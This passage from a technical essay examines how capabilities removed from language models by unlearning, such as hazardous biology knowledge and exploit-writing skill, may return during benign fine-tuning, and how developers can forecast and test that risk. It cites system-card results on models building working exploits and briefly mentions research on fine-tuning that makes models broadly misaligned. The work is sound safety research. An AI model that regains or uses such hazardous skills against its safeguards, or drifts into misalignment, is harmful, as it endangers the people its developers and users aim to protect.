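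Improving the weakest step can raise the overall rate the most. Making one of the strong steps perfect would raise it only from 15% to 16%, and making all three perfect would raise it to 20%. So the capability stays removed if the weak step is specific to the hazard, such as a laboratory finding that appears only in specialist papers. Training on a company's code base won't supply that finding, no matter how much it improves the other steps.

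The removal doesn't last if the weak step is general debugging or planning, because the developer is training the model in those skills. Few developers would remove debugging on purpose, but an unlearning edit aimed at cyberattacks may damage it, and the developer will want to repair it. The WMDP score might not rise when the capability returns, since WMDP questions test knowledge and the model may only have become better at using what it already knew.

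Real steps aren't independent. The model may fail every step on a difficult target, and an early mistake may ruin the later steps. In this example, though, the training at least doubles the overall success rate, however the steps depend on each other. Before the training, the rate is at most 20%, because it can't exceed the success rate of the weakest step. Afterwards, the steps fail 10%, 10%, 10% and 30% of the time, so at most 60% of attempts include a failed step, and the model completes the task at least 40% of the time.

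Retries are a more serious omission. A model that can detect when a step has failed can try again, and five independent attempts at the 0.2 step would produce at least one success 67% of the time. That is nearly as good as the training, without any change to the weights. A forecast therefore has to include the number of attempts the model gets.

The calculation also assumes there is only one route. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, describes a test in which Astra received the details of a known software flaw and failed to exploit it. The model then recalled a different flaw and used that one. An outside tool or a human expert could fill a gap in the same way.

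### Attempts to map how skills depend on each other

The worked example assumes that the steps are already known, but finding them in a real model is harder. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) bases its arrows on learning speed. An arrow runs from skill A to skill B if a model trained on an equal mixture of the two needs no more data to learn B than a model trained on B alone.

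Some of the links between skills are unsurprising. A model learned to write Spanish questions better when three quarters of its training data consisted of English question writing and of question answering in both languages. Its loss on the Spanish task was 4.1% lower than after the same amount of training on that task alone. Other links are odd. In a test with three-digit addition, a model learned to predict the ones digit in 32% fewer steps if it also trained on the tens digit, even though the ones digit can be worked out without it.

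How connected the skills look depends on how the researcher divides the data. Chen and colleagues' map contained 97.4% of the possible arrows when they treated the instruction types in the Alpaca dataset as skills, 3.9% when they used the sources in a collection of legal texts, and 42.7% when they used the task categories in a large set of instructions. A developer could therefore make hazardous biology look isolated from other skills or connected to them by choosing different categories.

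Chen and colleagues grouped a set of logic puzzles for which they already knew the skill each puzzle tested. Grouping the puzzles by their embeddings, which compare texts by meaning, put at most 39% of them in the right group. Grouping them by how the model's loss on each puzzle changed during training put 61% in the right group. This is another reason to distrust embedding distance as a predictor of whether a removed capability will return.

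Their cheaper method of drawing the map is closer to what a forecaster needs. It trains a model briefly on A alone and checks whether the loss on B falls, so it never trains on B. For a map of 59 harmless skills, that takes 59 short runs, whereas testing every pair would take more than 1,700. A simple rule then predicts the loss $L$ on the target skill from one round of training to the next:

$$L_{\text{next}} = L \times (1 - a)$$

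Here $a$ is the combined strength of the arrows from the skills in the training mixture. If training on code lowered the loss on a hazardous skill by 1% per round, fifty rounds would lower it by about 39%. The rule is a tool for choosing training data. It keeps $a$ fixed, so over a long run it has the same weakness as a gradient measured only at the start. The main experiments also used small models, with 125 million and 1.3 billion weights.

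A model that has learned the parts of a task may still be unable to combine them. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using image generators that drew a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. In the basic setup, training data with only four of the eight combinations could still show the model how to change each property.

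The models also learned to draw the missing combinations. They learned combinations that differed from every training example in two properties later than those that differed in one. The ability to combine properties appeared suddenly, although the models had been improving at each property for some time. Okawa and colleagues attribute the jump to the success rates for each property multiplying, as in the four-step example. If a model gets each of three properties right half the time, it gets all three right in 13% of pictures. If it gets each right 90% of the time, it gets all three right in 73%.

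Accuracy rose suddenly partly because Okawa and colleagues defined it as the product of three probabilities, one for each property. They also warn against applying the results directly to large models. But many hazardous tasks succeed only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities multiply in the same way. Tests of the separate steps can therefore give an earlier warning than tests of the whole task. If a model succeeds at each of four independent steps 30% of the time, it will complete the task less than 1% of the time. At 60% per step, it will complete the task about 13% of the time.

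A model may learn to combine skills soon after it learns the skills themselves. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) start from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, its training data and its loss. They derive that competence at combinations of skills should appear at nearly the same scale as competence at the individual skills. Their theory describes what happens as models and training corpora grow. Fine-tuning on 40,000 clinic notes changes neither by much, so the theory doesn't predict how soon a removed capability would return.

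A developer can also check whether an ability is close to appearing. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) shows that training on a specific task brings out the ability in weaker models than would otherwise have it, and that the amount of training data affects how strong a model must be to show it. The method uses this shift to predict how the next, stronger model will perform without such training. For a removed capability, the same test would mean training on the capability itself, so the result would be weak evidence about whether harmless data would revive it.

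### Cyber ability as a by-product of general training

The best-documented case in recent models is cybersecurity. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes an Anthropic model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to take control of software. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

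According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws, which a software company would want it to do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, similarly states that Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill at them "likely comes from general improvements in capability". In an evaluation of models' ability to find flaws in open-source software, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets, compared with 38.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

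The Firefox test in the same card scores the task in two stages, with half credit for gaining partial control of the program and full credit for a working exploit. The model starts from known crashes in the browser's code engine, without some of the browser's usual defences. Each model had 250 attempts. The last row below is calculated from the other two.

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
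| Attempts with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Working exploits as a share of attempts with at least partial control | 13% | 60% | 98% |

The rate of working exploits rose about sixfold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The early stage improved by a factor of about 1.3 and the late stage by a factor of about 4.7, so most of the rise came from the late stage, which had been weaker. This resembles the four-step example but doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because the last row counts only attempts that had already got partway.

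Long tasks depend on reliability as well as individual skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried an early version of Opus 5 on simulated attacks against whole networks. It completed one attack in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. On a better defended network, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any model before it. If a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of 23 independent steps, it finishes 9% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it finishes 63%. General training that only makes a model more careful could therefore have a large effect on such a task.

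None of this is strictly regrowth, because Anthropic did not remove hacking skill from Opus 4.8 and then see it return. The two models may also differ by much more than a round of benign training, and leaving out deliberate cyber training doesn't remove all text about security from the training data. Anthropic was right to say "likely", because isolating the effect of coding practice would take two otherwise identical models, only one of which received it.

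OpenAI's documents support the same conclusion, with an important exception. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) said that general improvements in its models also produced jumps in specialised fields such as cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports one such jump on a capture-the-flag exercise, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In this exercise, the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI linked the recent gains particularly to models working longer without supervision.

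The exception was GPT‑5.3‑Codex, released two months later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes it as the first model the company had directly trained to find software vulnerabilities, so general training can't account for all of its cyber skill. The announcement compares it with two earlier models, one general and one further trained for coding.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
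|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| Capture-the-flag exercises | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |

The extra coding training in GPT-5.2-Codex brought no gain on the capture-the-flag exercises, but it brought little gain on the coding tests either. The ten-point rise in GPT-5.3-Codex coincided with both direct training on vulnerabilities and a large improvement at terminal work, which most hacking requires, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Training on a dataset labelled "coding" therefore won't necessarily raise cyber skill. Terminal work looks more relevant to it than fixing bugs in a code base.

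### Attempts to hold cyber ability back

Anthropic has tried to limit a model's cyber skills without limiting its coding. ITPro reports that during the training of Opus 4.7, the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities. The Decoder notes that the same model improved greatly at coding.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, tested without safeguards, was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber evaluations. General training could have eroded the reduction in Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, or the gain could be the ordinary improvement of a newer model. Distinguishing these explanations would require a control model, a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction and then improved in the same way.

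Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld cyber training from both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was uneven. Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws in open-source software, where Mythos 5 made some progress on 80% of targets. But Opus 5 took complete control of only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

One explanation is that finding a flaw is mostly careful reading of code, which every coding model learns, while building an exploit takes specialised knowledge that the withheld training would have supplied. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also treat exploitation as more than one skill in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They were most concerned that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those blocks into a complete attack.

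However, withheld training can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic said it hadn't explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these skills either, and that model still wrote working exploits. Mythos models may be more capable in ways that matter late in a long task. If so, the gap in Opus 5 offers little protection, because the next round of general improvement could close it. Late-stage results on Firefox have already risen from 13% to 60%.

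Developers also have little reason to weaken the early stage. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 let any user search source code for vulnerabilities, because customers need to do this to secure their own software, but block some later steps. Anthropic took a similar approach with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with and without safeguards in hazardous fields. The safeguards restrict what users can get from the model but leave the skill in its weights, so later training has no removed skill to revive.

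### Hazardous knowledge that stays separate

Cyber skill may be close to the hardest capability to remove, because so much of it overlaps with ordinary programming. Other hazardous knowledge seems easier to separate from ordinary skills. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered text models regained no hazardous biology knowledge from training on Wikipedia articles, and in the protein models, data on other virus families did little to improve letter prediction for one family.

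The results for GPT-6 Astra also suggest that a model can improve greatly in one hazardous field and hardly at all in parts of another. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were tested on reverse-engineering problems, in which a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. With four attempts each, Sol solved 68.7% of the problems and Astra solved 99.2%. On a set of 226 challenges that involved attacking real software and hardware, Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86.

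Sol and Astra scored nearly the same on several biology tests. One test asks the model to predict how well altered virus shells will package genetic material. The correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements was 0.529 for Sol and 0.528 for Astra. In another, the model designs DNA sequences to bind particular proteins. Sol's designs beat those of an existing design program in 13.7% of comparisons, and Astra's did in 11.3%. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, run by the nonprofit SecureBio, Sol scored 66.5% and Astra 65.9%.

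These comparisons don't show which training produced the cyber gains, and OpenAI has retired the DNA test because it scores designs with another model's predictions rather than laboratory results. Some biology scores did rise. The score for predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein went from 0.30 to 0.40. Astra also achieved the highest score SecureBio had seen on a virology troubleshooting test.

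Scores also improved on biology tasks that involve a lot of programming. SecureBio asked models to read published papers and rebuild the biological AI systems described in them. A version of Astra without refusal training reached 83% of the published performance on average, compared with 69% for Sol. Ordinary coding practice may therefore increase biological hazards that depend on running such software, even if it doesn't increase those that depend on knowing a rare fact about a virus.

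## Combining the evidence into a forecast

No published system gives the probability that a particular round of benign training will revive a removed capability. *Measure, Don't Optimize* comes closest. Its J-Access score had a Spearman correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps an unlearned model took to recover forgotten facts, and of 0.35 with the share of facts it recovered beyond the gain in a control model that had never learned them. But the later training used other facts from the forget set, so it wasn't benign, and a correlation can help rank models but doesn't give the probability that any of them will cross a threshold. A developer who wants a probability has to estimate it from its own records, using methods from forecasts of other fine-tuning effects.

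### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer plans to train an edited model on the 40,000 clinic notes and wants to know the probability that the model's WMDP biology score will exceed 40% at some point in the run. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The developer starts with a base rate of 15%, because the score crossed the threshold in 12 of its 80 recorded earlier benign runs on edited models. A base rate can be hard to improve on. *MLE-World* (2026), which describes a model trained to predict the results of machine learning experiments, reports that averages for each task already predict many of the scores.

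The next step is to convert the base rate to odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A base rate of 0.15 gives odds of 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176. Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its frequency in runs that crossed divided by its frequency in runs that didn't.

High gradient alignment with the WMDP questions occurred in 7 of the 12 runs that crossed (58%) and 10 of the 68 that didn't (15%), so its multiplier is about 4. The clinic notes also have high alignment, which gives

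$$0.176 \times 4 = 0.706, \qquad \frac{0.706}{1 + 0.706} \approx 41\%.$$

A developer who can't compute gradients could compare the texts' subject and format instead.

The planned run starts from a model with a selective edit, which a developer can check with the FRAG score from Chen and colleagues or the TRIAGE classes from Ataee and Triantafillou. Selective edits occurred in 1 of the 12 runs that crossed (8%) and 19 of the 68 that didn't (28%), for a multiplier of 0.3:

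$$0.706 \times 0.3 = 0.212, \qquad \frac{0.212}{1 + 0.212} \approx 17.5\%.$$

The developer also has to consider the length of the run and whether it will train skills the capability depends on. If most of the 80 past runs were medical fine-tunes of similar length, the base rate already reflects both factors, so their multipliers stay at 1. A run ten times as long would need a different multiplier for length. A coding run on a model with its hacking skill removed would need a different multiplier for related skills, because it would train debugging, which hacking depends on.

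The 17.5% forecast is imprecise. With only 80 runs, the true base rate could plausibly be from 9% to 24%, which alone would put the forecast between 10% and 28%. The multiplier for selective edits also depends on a single failure. If two of the 20 selective edits had failed instead of one, with the total still at 12 failures, the multiplier would be 0.63 and the forecast 31%.

### Evidence that overlaps

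Multiplying the odds twice assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent both among the runs that crossed and among those that didn't, which is unlikely here. A selective edit changes weights that harmless data barely use, so harmless data should usually align less with the removed skill after such an edit. Low alignment may partly explain why selective edits lasted in past runs. The planned run has high alignment, so it lacks that protection, and a multiplier of 0.3 is too optimistic.

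Logistic regression deals with the overlap by estimating both effects together:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 A + b_2 S$$

Here $p$ is the probability of crossing, $A$ is 1 for high alignment and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is 1 for a selective edit and 0 otherwise. The multiplier for a selective edit when alignment stays the same is $e^{b_2}$. If only one of the 17 high-alignment runs had a selective edit, fitting the equation to all 80 runs gives 23% for the planned run instead of 17.5%.

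By using this equation, the developer still assumes that a selective edit multiplies the odds by the same amount whether alignment is high or low. Adding a term, $b_3 A S$, would let that amount vary with alignment, but the developer can't estimate $b_3$ from one run that had both features.

Lack of data is the main obstacle to fitting such a model. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events, here threshold crossings, for each weight in the regression, so twelve crossings are barely enough for one weight. Fitting weights for similarity, fragility, dependency and size would require at least 40 crossings, or about 270 runs at a 15% base rate. Runs that share a model or a dataset provide less information than the same number of unrelated runs. A developer with too few runs can penalise large weights, which pulls the multipliers toward 1, or pool its records with those of other developers.

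*Alignment Forecasting* is the closest published example of this approach, although it predicts bad behaviour rather than regrowth. Its logistic regression uses four signals available before training: how often the behaviour increased in past runs, how often the model already misbehaves, and two scores from a language model's reading of the dataset. One score measures how strongly the data push toward the behaviour being forecast, and the other is the highest such score for any bad behaviour. The two scores have a correlation of 0.97, so multiplying their separate effects would have counted almost the same evidence twice. Once the regression accounts for the broader measure, a higher score on the narrower one slightly lowers the forecast.

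On models and datasets left out of the fitting, the regression had an AUC of 0.801, and its probabilities differed from the observed rates by about five percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals in a prompt, ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUC of 0.785. But the mean squared error of its probabilities was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression. Always answering 22%, the share of cases in which the behaviour increased, would have given an error of about 0.17. So a language model may be able to tell which of two runs is riskier and still give probabilities that are less accurate than the base rate.

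A simple equation may also work better on new models. More flexible methods did better than the regression on weak models like those used for fitting, but worse on the stronger models held back for the final test. A developer forecasting regrowth in its next and most capable model would likewise have to fit its method on weaker models.

### Asking a language model to predict the result

Without such signals, language models forecast these side effects poorly. The 17 leading models in *Alignment Forecasting* had AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65 when prompted directly. They are better at predicting how well ordinary training will work.

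In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect scores on eight machine learning tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and the results accounted for about half of the variation in its predictions ($R^2$ = 0.49). All five models underestimated large changes. When a score moved by twice the typical spread, Opus 5.5 predicted a move of about 1.2 times the spread. This bias is a problem for forecasting regrowth because crossing a safety threshold usually takes a large change.

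Forecasts improve when the forecaster can see part of the run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models the settings and the first 20% of real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On fine-tuning runs, the best language models scored 0.63 to 0.65 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.55. On reinforcement learning rewards, which are much noisier, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13.

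Adding the complete curves of three related runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error in predicting loss curves by 39%, while letting models run code and search the literature made little difference. A developer that wants to forecast whether a removed capability will return therefore has good reason to save the hazard scores from every benign run, including those in which the capability did not return.

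The forecasters were much worse at predicting which runs would fail. When a failure was only 2% of the planned training away, the best language models distinguished failing runs from healthy ones with an AUC of 0.73. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general monitor caught 41% of failures. Like these failures, regrowth is uncommon and may not show in the training loss.

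Even a perfect forecaster would face some uncertainty. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) notes that identical configurations can lead to substantially different outcomes. *TasteVal* (2026) measures this variation by repeating 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. Language models' predictions closed half the gap between the error from simply repeating the last score and the error that chance makes unavoidable. A developer could repeat a few past benign runs with new seeds to estimate how much of its forecasting error comes from chance.

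### What a pilot run adds

In *Alignment Forecasting*, the dataset explained 33% of the variation in whether a behaviour emerged and the model explained 19%, after allowing for differences between behaviours. The pairing of a particular model with a particular dataset explained up to 40%, though that figure includes noise. A developer can test the pairing directly with a pilot run, which means training the edited model briefly on the planned data with the planned recipe and testing the removed capability along the way.

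A training-free score such as FRAG takes seconds, but it relies on assumptions about which weights the new data will use. A pilot run takes minutes or hours and shows what the optimizer does to the model. Gradient alignment describes the start of the same process, so it isn't independent of the pilot result, and the regression should include both rather than treat the pilot as a separate multiplier.

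*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of evidence as predictors of ordinary performance. The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B more than 1,300 times and predicted the MMLU score at the end of each run.

| Evidence used | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the loss in a 100-step pilot | 7.43 |
| Features of the dataset | 3.50 |
| Features of the pilot | 3.38 |
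| Features of both | 1.47 |

The pilot took about eight minutes, against roughly three hours for a full run, and doubling its length barely improved the predictions. The better predictor had an error of 3.38 points, compared with 7.43 for the straight line, because it had learned from past runs what signs such as an unstable loss usually lead to. The straight line only extends the trend from the beginning of the run. Luo and colleagues warn that a new base model may need calibration runs of its own. With 400 runs on Llama-3-8B, the error was 5.02 points.

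Even an accurate predictor raises many false alarms about rare outcomes. Luo and colleagues set a passing score that only 2.9% of runs reached. Their predictor selected 8.8% of runs and caught 84% of those that passed, but only about 28% of the runs it selected had passed. A regrowth alarm with the same performance would be wrong nearly three times out of four, though it could still be useful if checking an alarm takes little compute.

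### When extrapolation fails

Suppose a 100-step pilot raises the WMDP biology score from 30% to 31%. Extending that rise in a straight line predicts 40% after 1,000 steps, which is the threshold. But each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the one-point rise has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, which grows to 18 points when the line is extended tenfold. Using the same questions in both tests reduces this somewhat. Even without measurement error, the forecast will be wrong if recovery doesn't proceed at a steady rate.

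Recovery may start after the pilot has ended. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a similar delay in models fine-tuned on code, which learned the intended task first and became broadly misaligned late in training. Many training runs also start with a very low learning rate and raise it gradually, so an effect may not show at first. If the riskiest clinic notes come last in the dataset, a pilot on the first few thousand will miss them, so the developer should draw the pilot data at random from the whole set.

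Telling a forecaster what will change later in training can partly make up for a short pilot. Zhao and colleagues trained small models with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of the run. The run that was ahead at that point finished ahead in 46% of pairs of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, given a description of the change, picked the eventual winner in all 36 pairs.

Recovery may also peak early, as it did on TOFU, so a single test at step 100 could miss the highest score. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that recovery of facts in knowledge graphs instead grows as fine-tuning continues. It recommends judging a removal by its worst result across training steps and learning rates. A pilot needs frequent tests for the same reason.

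Recovery can also be abrupt. Suppose the probability of a removed answer rises from 0.1% to 1% during a 100-step pilot. Under the one-token formula from the kernel account, a constant push multiplies the odds by the same factor in each period, here about ten every 100 steps. The probability would then be about 9% after 200 steps, 50% after 300 and 91% after 400, whereas a linear extrapolation gives 3.7% after 400. The push may well weaken before then, but a developer should still record the probability of correct answers during the pilot as well as the number of questions the model gets right.

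### Comparing the model before and after a pilot

A pilot might revive knowledge that the developer's test doesn't cover. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, MNEME, for finding unexpected side effects of an update without testing every subject separately. It compares the model before and after the update.

Kassem and colleagues run both models on the same general text, about 200 million tokens, and record their activations at one layer. They train a *crosscoder*, a small network that describes both sets of activations with one shared list of roughly 100,000 features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they estimate whether the update made it stronger or weaker. A language model reads the passages that activate the feature most, describes what they have in common, and assigns the feature to a subject, such as religion or statistics.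 The result is a list of subjects in which the model has probably changed.

In three models trained with RMU to unlearn hazardous knowledge, MNEME was 92% to 98% accurate at identifying which MMLU subjects the unlearning had affected, compared with 47% for random choice. After benign training of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, MNEME identified harmful changes with 92.9% accuracy, but GPT-4o scored 94.1% by guessing from general knowledge, which probably included the fact that instruction data can weaken refusals.

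MNEME, which Kassem and colleagues describe as predicting side effects, predicts what tests would show about an update that has already happened. Half of its input comes from the updated model, so it can't assess a training run before any training. A pilot run would supply an updated model. The developer could compare the edited model with the model at the end of the pilot and check whether features related to dangerous viruses have strengthened, even if the WMDP score hasn't changed.

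Nobody has tested MNEME on regrowth in this way, and 100 steps may change the features too little to detect. Kassem and colleagues warn that general text can miss rare capabilities, and hazardous skills are often rare. Processing 200 million tokens twice may take more compute than the pilot itself, so the comparison makes most sense before a large run.

### Risk over many runs

A 5% risk may seem acceptable for one run, but developers and fine-tuning providers make many. If twenty runs each have an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one does is

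$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Keeping the total risk at 5% would require a risk of about 0.26% per run. Eighty past runs without a crossing would not show that the risk is this low, because they would also be compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%.

If twenty customers each train their own copy of the same edited model, the runs are not independent, because they all depend on the same edit. Suppose the edit has a one-in-four chance of being fragile, a fragile edit gives each run a 20% chance of crossing, and a sound edit never fails. Each run considered alone still has a 5% risk, and the expected number of crossings is still one, but the chance of at least one crossing is only about 25%. Crossings are more likely to occur together, so a provider that sees one should recheck the other copies.

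Training one model twenty times in succession can raise the risk. If each run raises the biology score by half a percentage point, the score goes from 30% to 40% over twenty runs, though no single run changes it noticeably. Earlier runs may also weaken a block without changing the score, which leaves less for a later run to undo. A developer who compares each run only with the one before it would miss this drift.

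Later training can overwrite what remains of the removed knowledge, so accumulation isn't inevitable. If the capability has stayed absent through several varied runs, the edit is also more likely to be sound. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a method called JensUn++ removed four topics from a model one after another, and after the last removal the model still showed no knowledge of the first three. This is encouraging, but all the later updates were themselves removals, which may preserve earlier ones better than training on clinic notes would.

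The developer needs a new forecast for each successive training run, based on new measurements of alignment and fragility in the current model. But it should keep the original threshold and measure the total rise from the score just after removal.

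## Testing the forecast before deployment

A developer that forecasts a 23% chance that training on the clinic notes will revive the capability should know how often runs with forecasts near 23% actually cross the threshold. It can't learn this from its 80 past runs, because it used them to build the forecast. Published tests of single predictors are even smaller, with 30 edited models for FRAG and 11 for TRIAGE, so the developer will probably have to test its forecasts on new runs of its own.

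### A study with harmless stand-ins

For most of the study, a laboratory could remove harmless capabilities, such as knowledge of chess openings, Roman law, cardiology, a little-used programming language and a set of invented people. The list should mix isolated facts, knowledge spread over many pretraining documents, and skills that depend on other skills, since hazardous capabilities also differ in these ways. Because the subjects are harmless, the laboratory can publish its questions and results for others to check.

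Suppose a developer removes five capabilities, one at a time, from models of three sizes using four unlearning methods, which produces 60 edited models. The developer then trains a separate copy of each edited model on each of eight harmless datasets, for 480 runs.

The never-learned control takes the most compute because it needs its own pretraining. One control per size can serve for all five capabilities if its pretraining leaves out all five subjects, so the laboratory needs three extra pretraining runs and 24 extra benign runs. But a model that has seen none of the five subjects may lack background knowledge that the edited models kept, and so may learn new material more slowly.

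*When Forgotten Facts Return* shows how much the control matters when facts imply one another. In a knowledge graph, a control model that was never trained on the deleted facts can partly infer them from the rest of the graph, so its score on them rises during ordinary training. Just after the deletion, one edited model ranked the deleted facts nearly as low as the control did. During later training, its score rose more than the control's, and the difference was about as large as the drop the deletion had caused. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same data on the same schedule, and if nobody chose that schedule with the edited model in mind. A laboratory can separately forecast the edited model's total rise and the part that exceeds the control's.

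Before each run, the laboratory writes down the probability that the score will cross the threshold. It also fixes the threshold, the questions and the rule for excluding models that the removal has wrecked. *Measure, Don't Optimize* tested a score for predicting which individual facts would return. The AUC was 0.504 when the researchers decided in advance whether a high or low score meant revival, and 0.555 when they did not. The gap is modest, but a forecaster who makes ten such choices after seeing the results can make a useless score look informative.

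### Holding out whole families

When *Measure, Don't Optimize* tested whether its score added anything to other predictors, it kept all the results from each edited model on the same side of the split between fitting and test data. A simpler test would fit the predictor on a random 80% of the runs and score it on the rest, but about six of each edited model's eight runs would then be used for fitting. The predictor could learn that a particular model is fragile and do well on its remaining two runs without learning anything that applies to a new model.

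Holding out individual models is too weak a test for a developer about to use a new removal method, because two models edited with RMU have much in common. The developer should hold out whole removal methods, model sizes and families of datasets. It should define those families by format as well as subject, since Yoon and colleagues revived forgotten names by training on questions about other people in the same format. Multiple-choice questions on law, for example, may belong in the same family as those on medicine.

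The test should also hold out capabilities, because the hazardous skill the developer cares about won't be in the study. The strictest version leaves out one capability, one method, the largest model size and two of the eight datasets at once. That leaves 144 of the 480 runs for fitting and only two test runs that are new in every respect. Repeating this for each combination of capability, method and dataset pair tests all 160 runs at the largest size.

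The laboratory should report results for each kind of hold-out separately. If forecasts fail only on new removal methods, the laboratory can repeat part of the study whenever it adopts a new method. If they fail on new datasets, they are of little use to a provider that sells fine-tuning, because every customer brings new data.

A predictor should be scored separately on the models that a developer might release, which excludes any that fail a test of forgetting. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, the correlation between J-Access and later revival fell from 0.35 to 0.18 among models that had passed the benchmark's test of forgetting. A predictor that mostly identifies failed removals can score well in a study but add almost nothing to the tests that a developer already runs.

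### Testing during the run

The laboratory should test the model from the first few steps of each run onward, because a capability can return after very little training. Feng and colleagues cite an RMU model whose score on the WMDP biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on a handful of examples from the retain set. The original model scored 64.4%, so the recovery fraction was 0.94. When comparing datasets, the laboratory should also train on each for the same number of steps, which BLUR did not do.

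Frequent testing causes more false alarms. If a model's true score is 38% and the threshold is 40%, a single test of about 1,270 questions has roughly a 7% chance of putting the model above the threshold by luck. Twenty tests would do so at least once 77% of the time if their errors were independent. The real figure is lower because every test uses the same questions, but it can still be large enough to distort the study. A simple remedy is to count a crossing only when a second set of questions confirms it.

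### Scoring the forecasts

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts in 1950 that suits this problem. For each run, let $p_i$ be the stated probability, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the run crossed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. The *Brier score* is the mean squared error:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Here are invented results for 100 held-out runs.

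| Stated probability | Runs | Runs that crossed | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 | 2.85 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 4.80 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 2.40 |

The Brier score is 10.05 / 100, or about 0.10. A forecaster who answered "15%" every time, the overall rate, would score 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. So these forecasts contain information, though less than the neat table might suggest.

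Their calibration is perfect, since 5% of the first group crossed, 20% of the next and 60% of the last. Real results will rarely match this well, even when the forecasts are sound. If ten runs each have a 60% chance of crossing, anything from three to nine crossings would be unremarkable, so a laboratory needs many runs in a group before it can call a forecast miscalibrated.

The *rate of missed revivals* is the share of crossings that occur in runs the developer does not test. If the developer tests every run with a forecast of 20% or more, it tests 40 runs and misses 3 of the 15 crossings, or 20%. If it tests only the runs with a forecast of 60%, it misses 9 of the 15, or 60%.

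A laboratory should look at this rate as well as the Brier score, which barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. If the forecaster had said 1% for the 60 safest runs, the forecast would have understated their risk fivefold, but the Brier score would have risen only from 0.1005 to 0.1015. The logarithmic score, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would have worsened by about 7%. For a dangerous capability, the difference between 1% and 5% may determine whether anyone examines the model again.

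### How much sixty clean runs prove

Suppose that a laboratory trains edited models on harmless data 60 times and sees no revival at all. If the true risk per run is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such luck would happen only one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%.$$

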